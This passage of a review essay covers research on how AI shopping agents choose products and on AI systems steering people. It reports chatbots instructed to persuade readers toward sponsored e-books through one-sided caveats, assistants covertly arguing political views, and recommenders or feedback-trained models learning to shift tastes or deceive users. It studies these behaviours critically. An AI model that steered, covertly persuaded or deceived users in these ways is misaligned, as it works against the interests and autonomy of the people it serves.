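When Claude Sonnet 4 did the shopping, a seller could charge more than twice as much in the top row as in the bottom row and sell equally well. A shopper's taste would not explain that difference. The penalty for sponsored products seems closer to what a shopper might want, but the researchers had assigned the "sponsored" tags at random, so the tags carried no information about quality. In a real shop, the sponsor also gets a better position, which could easily outweigh the penalty.

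Some of the tests had a correct answer. When eight products were identical except for small random price differences, GPT-4.1 failed to buy the cheapest one 13% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 failed 8% of the time. When one product had a rating 0.1 stars higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time. In some failures, the model's explanation was that the better offer was a display error or an outdated listing. Most of the pricing mistakes would cost a shopper only a few cents, so the position effect matters more.

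The favourites also changed when the model did. Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash during the study, and one Fitbit watch's share fell by about 25 percentage points. The most popular office lamp and toilet paper changed too. The shoppers' instructions and the products stayed the same.

Sellers can exploit these habits. When a second AI agent rewrote one product's description without inventing any features, that product's share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one mousepad gained 22 points with GPT-4.1 after a rewrite put its size, material and non-slip surface near the front of the title.

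Besbes and colleagues later ran the tests on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, all from late 2025. These models also favoured cheaper, better-rated and endorsed products, penalised sponsored ones, and differed in the positions they preferred.

The agents in ACES could not decline to buy. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) describes a test in which models compared products and could report that they had too little information. When they were given no request, three of the four models, including Claude Opus 4.8, did so every time. What an agent buys by default therefore depends partly on how its developers set up the task. A shopping service could let an agent that has too little information ask a question instead of requiring it to buy.

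### Reacting to ratings, prices and slogans

An agent that responds to ratings and bestseller labels might be a reasonable substitute for a shopper, since shoppers respond to them too. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared agents' choices with people's. Their system, ABxLab, alters web pages before an agent sees them. Each agent viewed two similar products in separate tabs and put one in the cart. In some trials, one product had an extra line, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a claim that the review site Wirecutter had picked it. They ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models, and 30 people made 1,500 choices between the same pairs of products.

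The figures show how many percentage points each feature added to the chance of selection:

| Who chose | Higher rating | Lower price | Added line | Added line, with ratings and prices equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62 | 25 | 13 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 33 | 37 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 34 | 31 | 56 |
| People | 5 | 9 | 10 | Not tested |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are far more easily influenced than people, but the human averages may hide individual preferences. Only the effect of the added line was statistically significant among the human shoppers, but a small average effect does not mean that each person ignored ratings. One person may have chosen by colour, another by brand and a third by price, so that no single feature explained much of the group's behaviour. The agents applied much the same rule every time. If a company used one agent to shop for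 all 30 people, it would lose the differences between their preferences, which a preference profile is meant to record.

The added line could also be useful information. Someone who knows nothing else about two equally priced kettles has a reason to buy the one that Wirecutter recommends, if the claim is true. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", another of the ten lines, is a real discount. A better sign that the agents follow a crude rule is that they responded to which product was cheaper or better rated, but not much to the size of the gap, although most travellers would care if the price difference between two hotels doubled.

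Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured the monetary value of such lines in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They took two matched products, added a line to one, and raised its price until the agent chose it only half the time. Six of the lines they tested won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the price increase needed to cancel that advantage ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or about €2 to €32 on a €150 room. A line's success at equal prices therefore doesn't show how much extra it could lead a shopper to pay. The products were headphones and coffee machines, and most of the models were old, so the amounts may not carry over to hotels or newer agents.

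Cherep and colleagues also gave six models a short description of the user. When the description said the user was on a tight budget, price dominated the choice and ratings counted for much less. When it said the user distrusted experts, the added expert recommendations had almost no effect. Encouragingly, a single sentence can override the agent's default. But the change was so abrupt that one stated preference largely displaced the others. A traveller who asks for somewhere quiet may still want the agent to consider the price.

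### More reasoning and the order of listings

Newer agents often reason before they choose, unlike the ACES models. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with field data on people. Agents were less likely to open listings further down the page, but the effect was smaller than for people. Position affected which product the agents chose mainly at low reasoning effort. The ACES models' lack of reasoning therefore probably explains part of the large position effect in that study.

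ABxLab's results only partly fit that explanation. When the two products had equal ratings, GPT-5 and o3, which reason before answering, showed no clear preference for either position. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons, but when ratings and prices were both equal, it was 47 percentage points less likely to choose the product it had viewed first. A shopper therefore can't assume that an agent ignores listing order just because it reasons before answering.

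### The same request at different prices

Even an agent that ignores position must weigh price against quality for a shopper who has mentioned neither. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models choices between real New York hotels, with prices, ratings and room details drawn from realistic ranges. The prompt was a request for a one-night stay, with no stated preferences. In one task, the options were a three-star hotel at $148 with a guest score of 8.0 and a four-star hotel at $281 with a score of 8.2. GPT-5.4 (2026) chose the cheaper hotel, while some smaller models chose the more expensive one.

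Across the same tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, at $393. At those rates, a traveller using Phi-4 Mini would pay $438 more for three nights than one who gave GPT-5.4 the same request.

Kireyev used a logit model here too, and divided each language model's weight on guest scores by its weight on price. This gives the extra amount the model would pay for one more point on the ten-point guest score, for a room costing about $250. It was $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano. A travel company that switched to a smaller version to save on computing could therefore unintentionally send its customers to more expensive hotels.

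Stronger models chose more consistently, but they did not agree more about what to choose. They may make fewer random errors while their preferences remain arbitrary. All 20 models with reliable estimates also valued guest scores more highly than people did in the studies Kireyev reviewed, most of which imply less than about $60 a point. This comparison is rough because nobody has given people the same tasks. The dollar amounts also depended heavily on the prompt. Phi-4 Mini's figure fell from $1,020 to $147 when it had to reason before answering.

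Some models also favour hotel chains, which could work against the traveller who prefers guesthouses. Of the 23 models whose choices depended on the options, 11 favoured all five big chains over an otherwise identical independent hotel, and seven still did so after Kireyev accounted for neighbourhood. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) instead found a slight penalty for chains, averaged over 12 mostly older models. The results may differ because the hotels in that study were invented, so the models could not use anything they had learned about real ones.

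Baig and colleagues also asked the models to explain their recommendations. Being listed first was worth about $12 a night on average, but the models did not give it as a reason. They cited brand more often than its tiny influence justified. Asking an agent why it chose a hotel is therefore an unreliable way to learn its habits. The models' choices did reflect what the prompt said about the traveller. Price counted most for a family on a budget, and environmental certification counted most for an eco-conscious couple.

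However, stating requirements does not always stop an agent from choosing a worse match. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, found that 12 agent models favoured products, hotels and research papers from certain websites. The agents chose an item from a favoured site about two-thirds of the time even when it met one requirement fewer than an item from a disfavoured site. Hiding the source weakened the preference.

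### Defaults in the agents on sale

The strongest evidence on current products comes from *Welcome to the B2A Economy* (Moore and Moore, 2026), which reports tests of Muse, Dots, Instinct and Grok Bot covering 1,270 prompts and 11,307 completed runs. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that backs AI companies, ran the tests with a partner whose customers include many companies that want agents to choose their products. The article is advice for such companies, and the firm has an interest in showing that agents are important customers and that sellers can influence them.

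For broad requests, a product that one agent picked had a 73% chance of being picked by at least one of the other three. In nearly a quarter of cases, all four agents had the same top product. Any two agents would have agreed less than 73% of the time, probably 40% to 57% if the first two figures both refer to top picks. There was no comparison with human shoppers, but that is a lot of agreement for products with so many alternatives.

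This may be partly because the agents consider few options. Muse, the only one of the four that shows its full research log, almost always starts with Meta's catalogue and retrieves at most 50 products. When it also searches with a browser, it opens three product pages on average. The agents then choose mainly by price and reviews. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) reports the same tendency in the laboratory, where agents with no stated values leaned towards cheap products and treated star ratings and bestseller badges as reasons to buy.

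A small amount of information about the shopper could reverse the choice. When agents had to choose between two hairdryers, they picked the cheaper Shark over the Dyson in 91% of runs, but if the shopper had fine or colour-treated hair, they picked the Dyson in 51%. When asked for a general recommendation for design software, agents named Canva in 78% of runs and Adobe in none, but they always picked Adobe for someone who needed professional-level work.

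Most people know their hair type, so in this example the agent could have learned the missing preference by asking one question. Moore and Moore report that the agents first check what they remember about the user, so a long-standing customer might get the Dyson without being asked. But remembering more may not be enough, since detailed profiles did not noticeably help agents match people's choices in the Rufus study.

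### What a seller can learn from an agent's purchases

Bookings are harder to interpret as implicit feedback when an agent makes them. The earlier estimates of whether a traveller wanted a quiet hotel or a central one worked only because the two kinds of traveller click differently. Suppose instead that an agent with no information about its user books the quiet hotel 60% of the time for both kinds, and that the site starts with even odds. The estimated probability that the traveller wants quiet then stays at 50% after any number of bookings. A site that treated those bookings as the traveller's own choices would be learning which hotels the agent tends to book.

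Even when an agent knows exactly what its user wants, the seller may not find out. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (Gupta, 2026) gives the example of two customers whose agents book the same hotel. One wants quiet and the other wants to be near a meeting, and at current prices the hotel is the best choice for both. The bookings look identical, so the platform cannot tell whether these customers would prefer soundproofing or better transport links.

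Gupta's mathematics makes the problem precise. Suppose agents book one type of hotel 80% of the time and another type 20% of the time, for both groups of customers. Choosing soundproofing over transport would be worth 0.5 to each customer who wants quiet and −0.3 to each customer with a meeting. If a share $p$ of customers want quiet, the average value is

$$\Delta = 0.5p - 0.3(1-p)$$

Soundproofing is the better investment if $p$ is above 37.5%. But the split in the log is 80–20 whatever the value of $p$, so the platform can conclude only that $\Delta$ lies between −0.3 and 0.5. More bookings would not narrow this range. The platform would need other evidence, such as a survey or a record of what each customer asked for.

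Gupta had GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano make 4,800 choices for simulated customers with known preferences, then tried to infer from the logs which of two improvements those customers would value more. All 36 comparisons were inconclusive. GPT-5.4 Mini chose the best option for the customer 73% of the time and GPT-5.4 Nano 56%, but Mini's log was no more useful. Every comparison was also inconclusive when the log came from a program that always made the best choice.

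In a follow-up, the agents also reported each customer's most important preference. These reports settled three of nine comparisons for each model, while the choices alone settled none. A simple program that read the preferences from the customer's instructions settled seven. Gupta therefore recommends recording the relevant preferences with each purchase.

The study used invented customers and preferences and a deliberately cautious statistical method. Gupta acknowledges that the 36 failures may be partly due to too little data rather than an inherent limit of the logs. The logs recorded only the type of product chosen and, in some cases, its general context. A site might learn more if it stored every option the agent considered. Human purchases can be just as ambiguous, and Gupta does not claim that delegation creates the problem.

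### What an agent's choices reveal about one person

An agent that adapts to its user can reveal information about that person, even if sellers learn little about their customers as a group. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that an outsider, such as a service provider, can infer some of what an agent holds about its user from the choices it makes in ordinary dealings, without seeing its stored records. For example, if an agent consistently books step-free rooms without being asked, its user may have difficulty with stairs.

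This worked in benchmark tests and in several real systems, including commercial memory services. Hiding or summarising the original records did not prevent it, because the information still affected what the agent did. Filtering the agent's responses left much of the information exposed. Stronger controls reduced the exposure but made the agent less useful to its owner.

The two papers are compatible, although they might seem to disagree about whether an agent's choices reveal what its user wants. Gupta asks whether a limited log of purchases can show which improvement a whole population would value, while Li and colleagues ask whether an outsider who observes one agent in detail can learn some of the facts it acts on. Choices are informative only where different preferences would lead to different choices. In Gupta's hotel example, different preferences lead to the same booking, whereas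 a need for step-free access changes which rooms an agent will accept. Gupta also says that richer observations might resolve what the logs could not.

Both results can hold for the same traveller. A hotel might be unable to tell from agents' bookings whether its guests want thicker walls, while a company that deals repeatedly with one guest's agent might work out that the guest has a disability. Making an agent follow its user's preferences more closely is the remedy for default tastes, but it adds to this risk because the agent's choices then reveal more of those preferences.

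The outsider learns only what the agent has stored, which may be wrong. Shaikh and colleagues' system, for example, inferred an interest from a phishing email. An agent that acted on such a mistake could buy the wrong things and give other companies a false impression of its user.

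## Experiments on steering shoppers

A company that runs a shopping assistant can instruct it to promote the products that earn the company the most. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how much such an instruction changes what people choose.

### Choosing an e-book with a biased assistant

The two experiments involved 2,012 regular readers of e-books in the United States. Each person browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, with an average price of $7.40, and chose one to receive afterwards. A program marked a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored.

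In January 2026, the researchers compared three ways of promoting the sponsored books. A search page listed them above the other results. A neutral chatbot offered five books at a time, with the sponsored one first, but described them all in the catalogue's words. A persuasive chatbot used the same layout and had instructions to talk people into choosing the sponsored book.

In February, the researchers tested two more versions of the persuasive chatbot. One came with a warning that it would promote some books, and each of those books had a "Sponsored" label. The other had instructions to hide its intentions. Each chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

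After choosing a book, people could keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Kept the book over $1 | Change once told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
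| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot persuaded | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Chatbot persuaded, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot persuaded subtly | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

Random choice would give 20%, so a place at the top of the list made little difference, and switching from search to chat also made little difference. But the instruction to persuade had a large effect with every model. The results ranged from 48% for GPT-5.2 to 68% for Claude Opus 4.5, though with about 80 people per model, the differences between models could be due to chance.

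Fewer than one in four people who used the persuasive chatbot reported any bias. Those who did usually identified the sponsored books correctly, as 80% of the books they named were sponsored. If people who noticed nothing are scored as zero, average accuracy was 17.9% for the persuasive chatbot, 35.1% with labels, 9.5% for the subtle version, about 3% for the search page and about 4% for the neutral chatbot.

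### How the chatbots persuaded

Salvi and colleagues listed eleven techniques and had three language models mark which ones appeared in each description. A technique counted only if all three agreed. The persuasive chatbot's descriptions of sponsored books were 96 percentage points more likely to use superlatives or emotional language than its descriptions of other books. They were also more likely to link the book to the reader's stated tastes (65 points), make unverifiable claims about its acclaim (43 points) and use its popularity as a selling point (33 points). Provably false claims were rare, with a gap of only 3 points.

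The chatbot described non-sponsored books less favourably than the catalogue did. It was 55 percentage points more likely to add caveats to them and 42 points more likely to dismiss them in a flat line or two. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

These caveats and flat descriptions were most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book, followed by links to the reader's tastes. Praise showed no clear association, perhaps because the models praised almost every sponsored book, which left little variation to compare. The models chose their own techniques in each conversation, so these associations do not prove that the caveats changed anyone's mind.

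A hotel assistant could do the same thing without lying. It might write a warm paragraph about why a sponsored high-rise hotel suits a first visit to Lisbon, then give the guesthouse one line and a warning about its stairs. The stairs may really be steep, but the traveller can't see that the assistant looked for drawbacks in only one of the hotels, which makes this closer to manipulation than to open persuasion.

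When told to be subtle, the models mostly stopped writing flat descriptions of the non-sponsored books (the gap fell from 42 points to 8) and linked books to the reader's tastes less often. As a result, people chose sponsored books a third less often, but still nearly twice as often as with the search page.

### Whether people wanted the books

In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, people who had been through persuasion by chatbots kept their books about as often as everyone else. The researchers conclude from this that the chatbots generated "genuine conviction". That seems too strong, because roughly two-thirds of all participants preferred $1 to a book with an average price of $7.40, and in a pilot almost everyone took $2. The persuaded readers were therefore about as weakly attached to their choices as the others.

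The comparison also includes everyone in each group, although persuasion changed the choices of only about 39 people in 100. Allowing for sampling error, the share of people who kept their books could be anywhere from 4.7 percentage points lower with the persuasive chatbot than with the search page to 13.8 points higher. If the other 61 kept their books at the usual rate of 33%, the rate among the 39 could be anywhere from about 21% to 69%. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether those 39 were less attached to their books than other people were, or much more attached.

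The decision people made after learning the truth is a stricter test. Of the roughly 152 people who had used the persuasive chatbot and kept their book, 26 (17%) now took the dollar, compared with 10 of about 133 (8%) who had used the search page. A few people in each group switched from the dollar to the book. Most people stood by their choice, and some of the switching to the dollar could have come from the explanation itself, which described the experiment as a study of manipulation and could have put people off a book they liked.

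Customer surveys would not have exposed the steering. People rated their experience with the persuasive chatbot at 4.16 out of 5, the same as the neutral chatbot and higher than the search page (3.85). People in every group rated their confidence that the book suited them at about 3.8.

The readers already wanted a book of the kind they described, and the search tool returned five that roughly fitted. Because sponsorship was random, the sponsored book was on average no better a match than the other four, so better inference of readers' preferences cannot explain why so many more people chose it. The chatbot mostly created whatever preference they had for that book over the others.

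How much a reader loses by taking a sponsored book depends on how well they could have chosen alone. Suppose a book's value to the reader is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10. The best of five books is worth 8.3 on average, and the other four average 4.2. Taking a sponsored book instead of the best one loses about 4 points for a reader who would have picked the best, but nothing on average for a reader who cannot tell the five apart. The study did not follow people until they had read their books, so it does not show which case is more common.

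Because products were sponsored at random, the study also does not test inferred preferences. Salvi and colleagues suspect that sponsored products matched to each shopper would be even more persuasive. Matched products might also do less harm, since they would be closer to what the shopper would have chosen. Shoppers and anyone auditing the assistant would then find it much harder to tell steering from good advice.

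Participants were probably easier to persuade than they would be in a shop, because they weren't spending their own money and the researchers had asked them not to look up the books elsewhere.

### Labels and warnings

The labels and warning lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The plausible range runs from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase, so labels may still have an effect. The labelled version ran two weeks after the unlabelled one, which could also have affected the result. Even with a 15-point reduction, 46% of people would have chosen a sponsored book.

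Only 40% of the people who saw the warning and labels said the chatbot was biased. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the rest may have registered the labels without connecting them to what the chatbot was telling them. A label identifies the book that someone paid to promote. It does not point out the caveats that the chatbot added to the other four. Some models even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. (AI shopping agents, by contrast, slightly penalised products with a "Sponsored" tag.)

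Political messages show a similar pattern. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans saw messages about public policy labelled as written by an AI or by a human expert. Most people believed the labels, but the labels did not change how persuasive the messages were. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* describes studies in which people saw political adverts that either matched or did not match their personality. The matched adverts were more persuasive, even when people knew about the targeting.

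In the e-book experiment, using the catalogue's descriptions for all five books worked much better than a label. The neutral chatbot did this, and although it also put sponsored books first, only 26.8% of people chose one. A rule requiring assistants to describe paid and unpaid products in the same way would address the cause directly. It would also be easier to check than a rule against bias, since an auditor could count the words and caveats each product gets.

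### Matching adverts to personality

The chatbots in the e-book study could refer to tastes that readers had told them about. A company might also use unstated traits that it has inferred from a customer's behaviour. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known test of this idea.

Facebook did not let advertisers target personality directly, so Matz and colleagues used a database that paired millions of users' Likes with their answers to a personality questionnaire. Liking "Making People Laugh", for example, was associated with extraversion, and liking the science-fiction series *Stargate* was associated with introversion. The researchers then bought adverts aimed at people with one of those Likes, so they estimated each person's personality from a single Like.

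Their first campaign showed 3.1 million women adverts for a beauty retailer, some written for extraverts and others for introverts. Women who saw an advert that matched their estimated personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy. Purchases rose from about 10 per 100,000 women to 15, or one extra purchase for every 19,000 women who saw a matching advert. In a second campaign, for a crossword app, people were 1.31 times as likely to install it if the advert matched their openness to new experiences. A third campaign promoted a puzzle game to an audience that was introverted on average. An advert about winding down after a hard day did 1.15 times as well as the company's usual one, which promised "intense action".

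In 2018 Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that these were not properly randomised experiments. Matz and colleagues chose an audience for each advert, but Facebook's algorithm determined which members of that audience saw it, favouring people likely to respond. A matched advert might therefore have sold more because it reached keener buyers. Matz and colleagues replied that the algorithm was highly unlikely to explain their results. In their original analysis, the effects had also held after they accounted for age and, in the crossword campaign, gender.

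The published figures give the objection some support. In the crossword campaign, 18,210 people with low openness saw the matching advert but only 8,926 saw the mismatched one, which a random even split would not produce. Almost all of the campaign's effect came from the low-openness audience. Among people with high openness, slightly more installed the app after seeing the mismatched advert (0.53%) than the matching one (0.48%), though this difference could be due to chance.

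The beauty campaign's groups were much closer in size. Among women who clicked on an advert, 4.6% of those who clicked on a matching one went on to buy, compared with 3.0% of those who clicked on a mismatched one, a difference of 86 purchases. Matching adverts did not attract more clicks. They may have made visitors more inclined to buy, or they may have reached women who were already more inclined to buy. It is impossible to tell which from the experiment's design.

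In *Algorithm or Creative?*, Pal and Susarla (2026) used a three-group campaign on Meta to separate the algorithm's effect on an advert's audience from the effect of the visible text. One group saw an ordinary advert, the second saw the same advert with a line of text aimed at women, and the third saw the ordinary advert while the algorithm also received the added line. The algorithm's response to the line raised the share of women in the audience by 2.07 percentage points, while the visible text lowered it by 0.68. With an ordinary two-group test, researchers would have seen only the net rise of 1.39 points and attributed it to the text.

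This shows that a few words can change who sees an advert, but not that such a change produced the 2017 results. A two-point shift in the share of women is small, and the beauty campaign reached only women anyway. But when only about one person in 8,000 buys something, even small differences in who sees which advert could affect a campaign's results.

### Personalised and generic messages

The first two campaigns also compared matched adverts with mismatched ones. A difference in response could mean that a good match attracts people, that a bad match puts them off, or both. A shop deciding whether to use inferred traits needs to know whether a personalised message beats a good generic one, which this comparison doesn't show.

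*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared generic charity appeals with appeals written for the recipient's demographic group. The targeted appeals raised more than the generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals written for the wrong group did worse than generic ones in both. The paper's explanation is that the human writers in the more successful study were addressing people like themselves, whereas those in the other had to write for several groups.

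Mismatched messages therefore seem to do harm more reliably than matching ones help. If a matching message raised the chance of a booking by one percentage point and a mismatched one lowered it by two (invented figures), personalisation would increase bookings overall only if the profile was right more than two-thirds of the time. Shaikh and colleagues' system would have narrowly passed that threshold, with 76% of its statements rated accurate.

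Most studies of adverts have measured what people say they would buy instead of actual purchases. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), matching an AI-written advert to people's openness raised their average intention to buy from 3.69 to 4.14 out of 5. Matching adverts to neuroticism made no such difference. An earlier study, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, tested an iPhone advert written for extraverts. The price people said they would pay rose by $33 with each standard deviation of extraversion.

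Nobody had to pay the $33, and what people say after a persuasive message can differ from what they do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which an AI agent's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change what they gave to charity. It also cites large studies in which messages tailored to the individual worked little better than strong generic ones.

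Fang and colleagues ran the test closest to real shopping, using marketing notifications. The platform's staff could not write enough different messages for hundreds of millions of customers, so many people had been getting identical ones. A language model could write millions of different messages. Customers engaged with these more, but sales did not clearly rise. The test also changed both the writer and the degree of personalisation, so even a clear rise in sales would not have shown that knowing the customer helped.

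Together, these results suggest that inferred traits add only modestly and unreliably to persuasion. By comparison, instructing the chatbot in the e-book study to persuade added 34 points to the neutral chatbot's result, without any stored profile.

A booking site could test how personalized messages affect its own customers. One model would write three messages about the same hotel, using the customer's own profile, another customer's profile or no profile, and the site would randomly choose which one each customer sees. Comparing completed stays across the three groups would show whether using the customer's own profile increases sales. The site could also ask guests afterwards whether they would choose the hotel again, to learn whether using the profile leads people to hotels that suit them.

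### Eight weeks of hints and one open argument

A chatbot was much less persuasive when it could argue its case only at relevant moments. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose assistant and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary assistant for eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

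The single open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. The eight weeks of hints moved it by about 1 point, and the true effect could easily be zero.

The main obstacle was that the assistant raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers had chosen one connected to work and money, and later added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. Four in ten people never encountered it. Those who did got a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument. Even for them, the effect was only about a fifth as large as the open argument's.

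Timing explains some of the remaining gap. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open argument minutes after it ended, whereas many of the hints were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who'd had an opening for the subject in the day before that survey, the hints had about three times their average effect, but still less than a third of the open argument's. This comparison was not part of the original plan, and the people in it were not a random group.

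Even though the argument was hidden, people who got the hints rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. In the open conversation, people rated the chatbot as far more likely to be trying to persuade them, but it still changed many of their minds. This fits the evidence on labels, since recognising an attempt to persuade did not make people immune to it.

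Someone who asks a shopping assistant for a hotel in Lisbon has already raised the subject and wants to hear about hotels at length, so every such request is a chance to promote one. Mentioning a hotel in an unrelated conversation, such as one about spreadsheets, would probably have as little success as the hints about basic income.

Shoppers are also less likely than voters to have a view that the assistant must overcome. In a US election study described in PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a six-minute conversation with a chatbot moved support for the presidential candidates by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale. The scale measures warmth towards a candidate, so the figure is not directly comparable with the share of people who chose a sponsored book. But most voters had known about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris for years, while few of the readers probably had opinions about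 five books they had just seen.

The logit model used earlier for AI agents shows why this matters. Going from the neutral chatbot to the persuasive one raised the share of sponsored choices from 26.8% to 61.2%, which multiplies the odds by about 4.3. Suppose a reader has no favourite among five books and would choose each 20% of the time. Multiplying the odds by 4.3 raises the sponsored book's chance to 52%:

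$$\frac{0.20}{0.80} \times 4.3 \approx 1.08 \qquad \frac{1.08}{1+1.08} \approx 52\%$$

Now suppose the reader would choose a clear favourite 83% of the time and each of the others about 4% of the time. If one of those others is sponsored, the same push raises its chance of being chosen to only about 16%. The push therefore changes the choice of about 12 readers in 100, compared with 32 in the earlier case. The real gap may be wider, because people with a favourite may also be harder to persuade.

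The traveller from the earlier sections would therefore be easiest to steer on the food tour. They would probably object to a room at twice their budget, and a photograph of the tower might be enough to bring out their dislike of large hotels. But they have no view about food tours, so an assistant's enthusiasm for one operator and faint praise for the others could settle the choice.

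## Simulations of systems rewarded for sales or approval

The persuasive chatbots in the e-book study promoted sponsored books because researchers told them to. But a system can also learn to change what people want without anyone intending it, if its training rewards future clicks or purchases. It can earn that reward by serving a person's existing tastes or by shifting the person towards tastes that are easier to predict or satisfy.

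Suppose a traveller who likes guesthouses will book two trips through the same site. If the site recommends guesthouses, it earns 5 from each trip. If it recommends resorts, it earns only 4 from the first trip because the traveller is less keen on them. But the traveller comes to like resorts during the stay, and because resorts are more profitable, the site earns 8 from the second trip.

| What the site does | First trip | Second trip | Total |
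|---|---|---|---|
| Serves the current taste | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Shifts the taste | 4 | 8 | 12 |

A system trained to maximise the next booking recommends guesthouses, and one trained to maximise the total recommends resorts. The second trip need not count in full. If the system multiplies later earnings by $\delta$, it chooses resorts whenever

$$4 + 8\delta > 5 + 5\delta, \quad \text{which means} \quad \delta > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

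A system can learn to change customers' tastes without being programmed to, if training tries both approaches and keeps the one that earns more. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a media feed, tastes stayed fixed, so asking people what they wanted could expose the problem. Here, a survey after the second trip would miss it, because the customer's tastes would have changed and the customer would be satisfied.

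### Simulated users whose tastes can move

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) looked for this effect in a simulation that represents each user's taste as an angle. Most users start near 130°. Users choose more consistently when their tastes are near 80° and especially near 270°, so a recommender can get more engagement from them at those angles. After each choice, a user's taste drifts towards the kinds of content the user expects the recommender to serve well.

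The researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement at the next step and another to maximise it over the long term. The long-term recommender moved users' tastes far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The short-term recommender moved them in the same direction, though less strongly, so a recommender can do harm even if it optimises only for the next step.

The researchers scored users' choices against three standards: the users' tastes at the time, their starting tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if a recommender had shown them items at random.

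| What the recommender maximised | By current tastes | By starting tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-step engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender did best in the "current tastes" column, which corresponds to an ordinary engagement measure, but its recommendations had no value when judged by users' starting tastes.

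The penalty adds the other two scores to the training objective. In the example of the two trips, suppose the traveller's original taste would value the second resort stay at only 2. Adding a score based on that taste gives guesthouses 10 + 10 = 20 and resorts 12 + 6 = 18, so the system now recommends guesthouses. In the simulation, the penalty cut engagement by about 30% compared with the unpenalised long-term recommender. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but a company might disagree.

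A real platform cannot observe tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a neural network to estimate them from what users saw and chose. Its estimates ranked the penalised and unpenalised recommenders correctly, but they gave the unpenalised recommender a score of 2.05 by the random-recommendation standard, when its true score was −1.09. A company relying on those estimates could have identified the better recommender and still judged the worse one acceptable.

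### Which tastes count as unshifted

Any such penalty needs a baseline, and both of the study's baselines have problems. Penalising every change from a traveller's starting tastes would discourage a site from introducing them to guesthouses they would be glad to know about. A first-time visitor has no starting taste for food tours, so there is nothing to compare their later tastes with.

Random recommendations let tastes change, but they still reflect the catalogue. If nine in ten of a site's Lisbon listings are large hotels, a random page will show mostly those, and the "natural" taste may drift towards them. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare against a person who could see and consider everything available, but nobody can collect data on such a person. They describe their baselines as cautious approximations that will sometimes penalise harmless changes.

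The simulation also assumes that recommendations can change tastes, and the researchers deliberately chose conditions in which changing them was rewarded. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) provides some laboratory support for the assumption. Recommendations influenced people's song preferences, particularly when people trusted the system, and trust depended on how accurate it had been. A recommender that serves people well at first may therefore become better able to change their tastes later. But a changed song rating in a laboratory may not last, and it is a much smaller change than a new taste in holidays.

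### Learning whom to mislead

A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings can earn them by being useful or by misleading the user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on feedback from simulated users. In each round, they trained it to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and to avoid replies like those in the worst-rated sixteenth.

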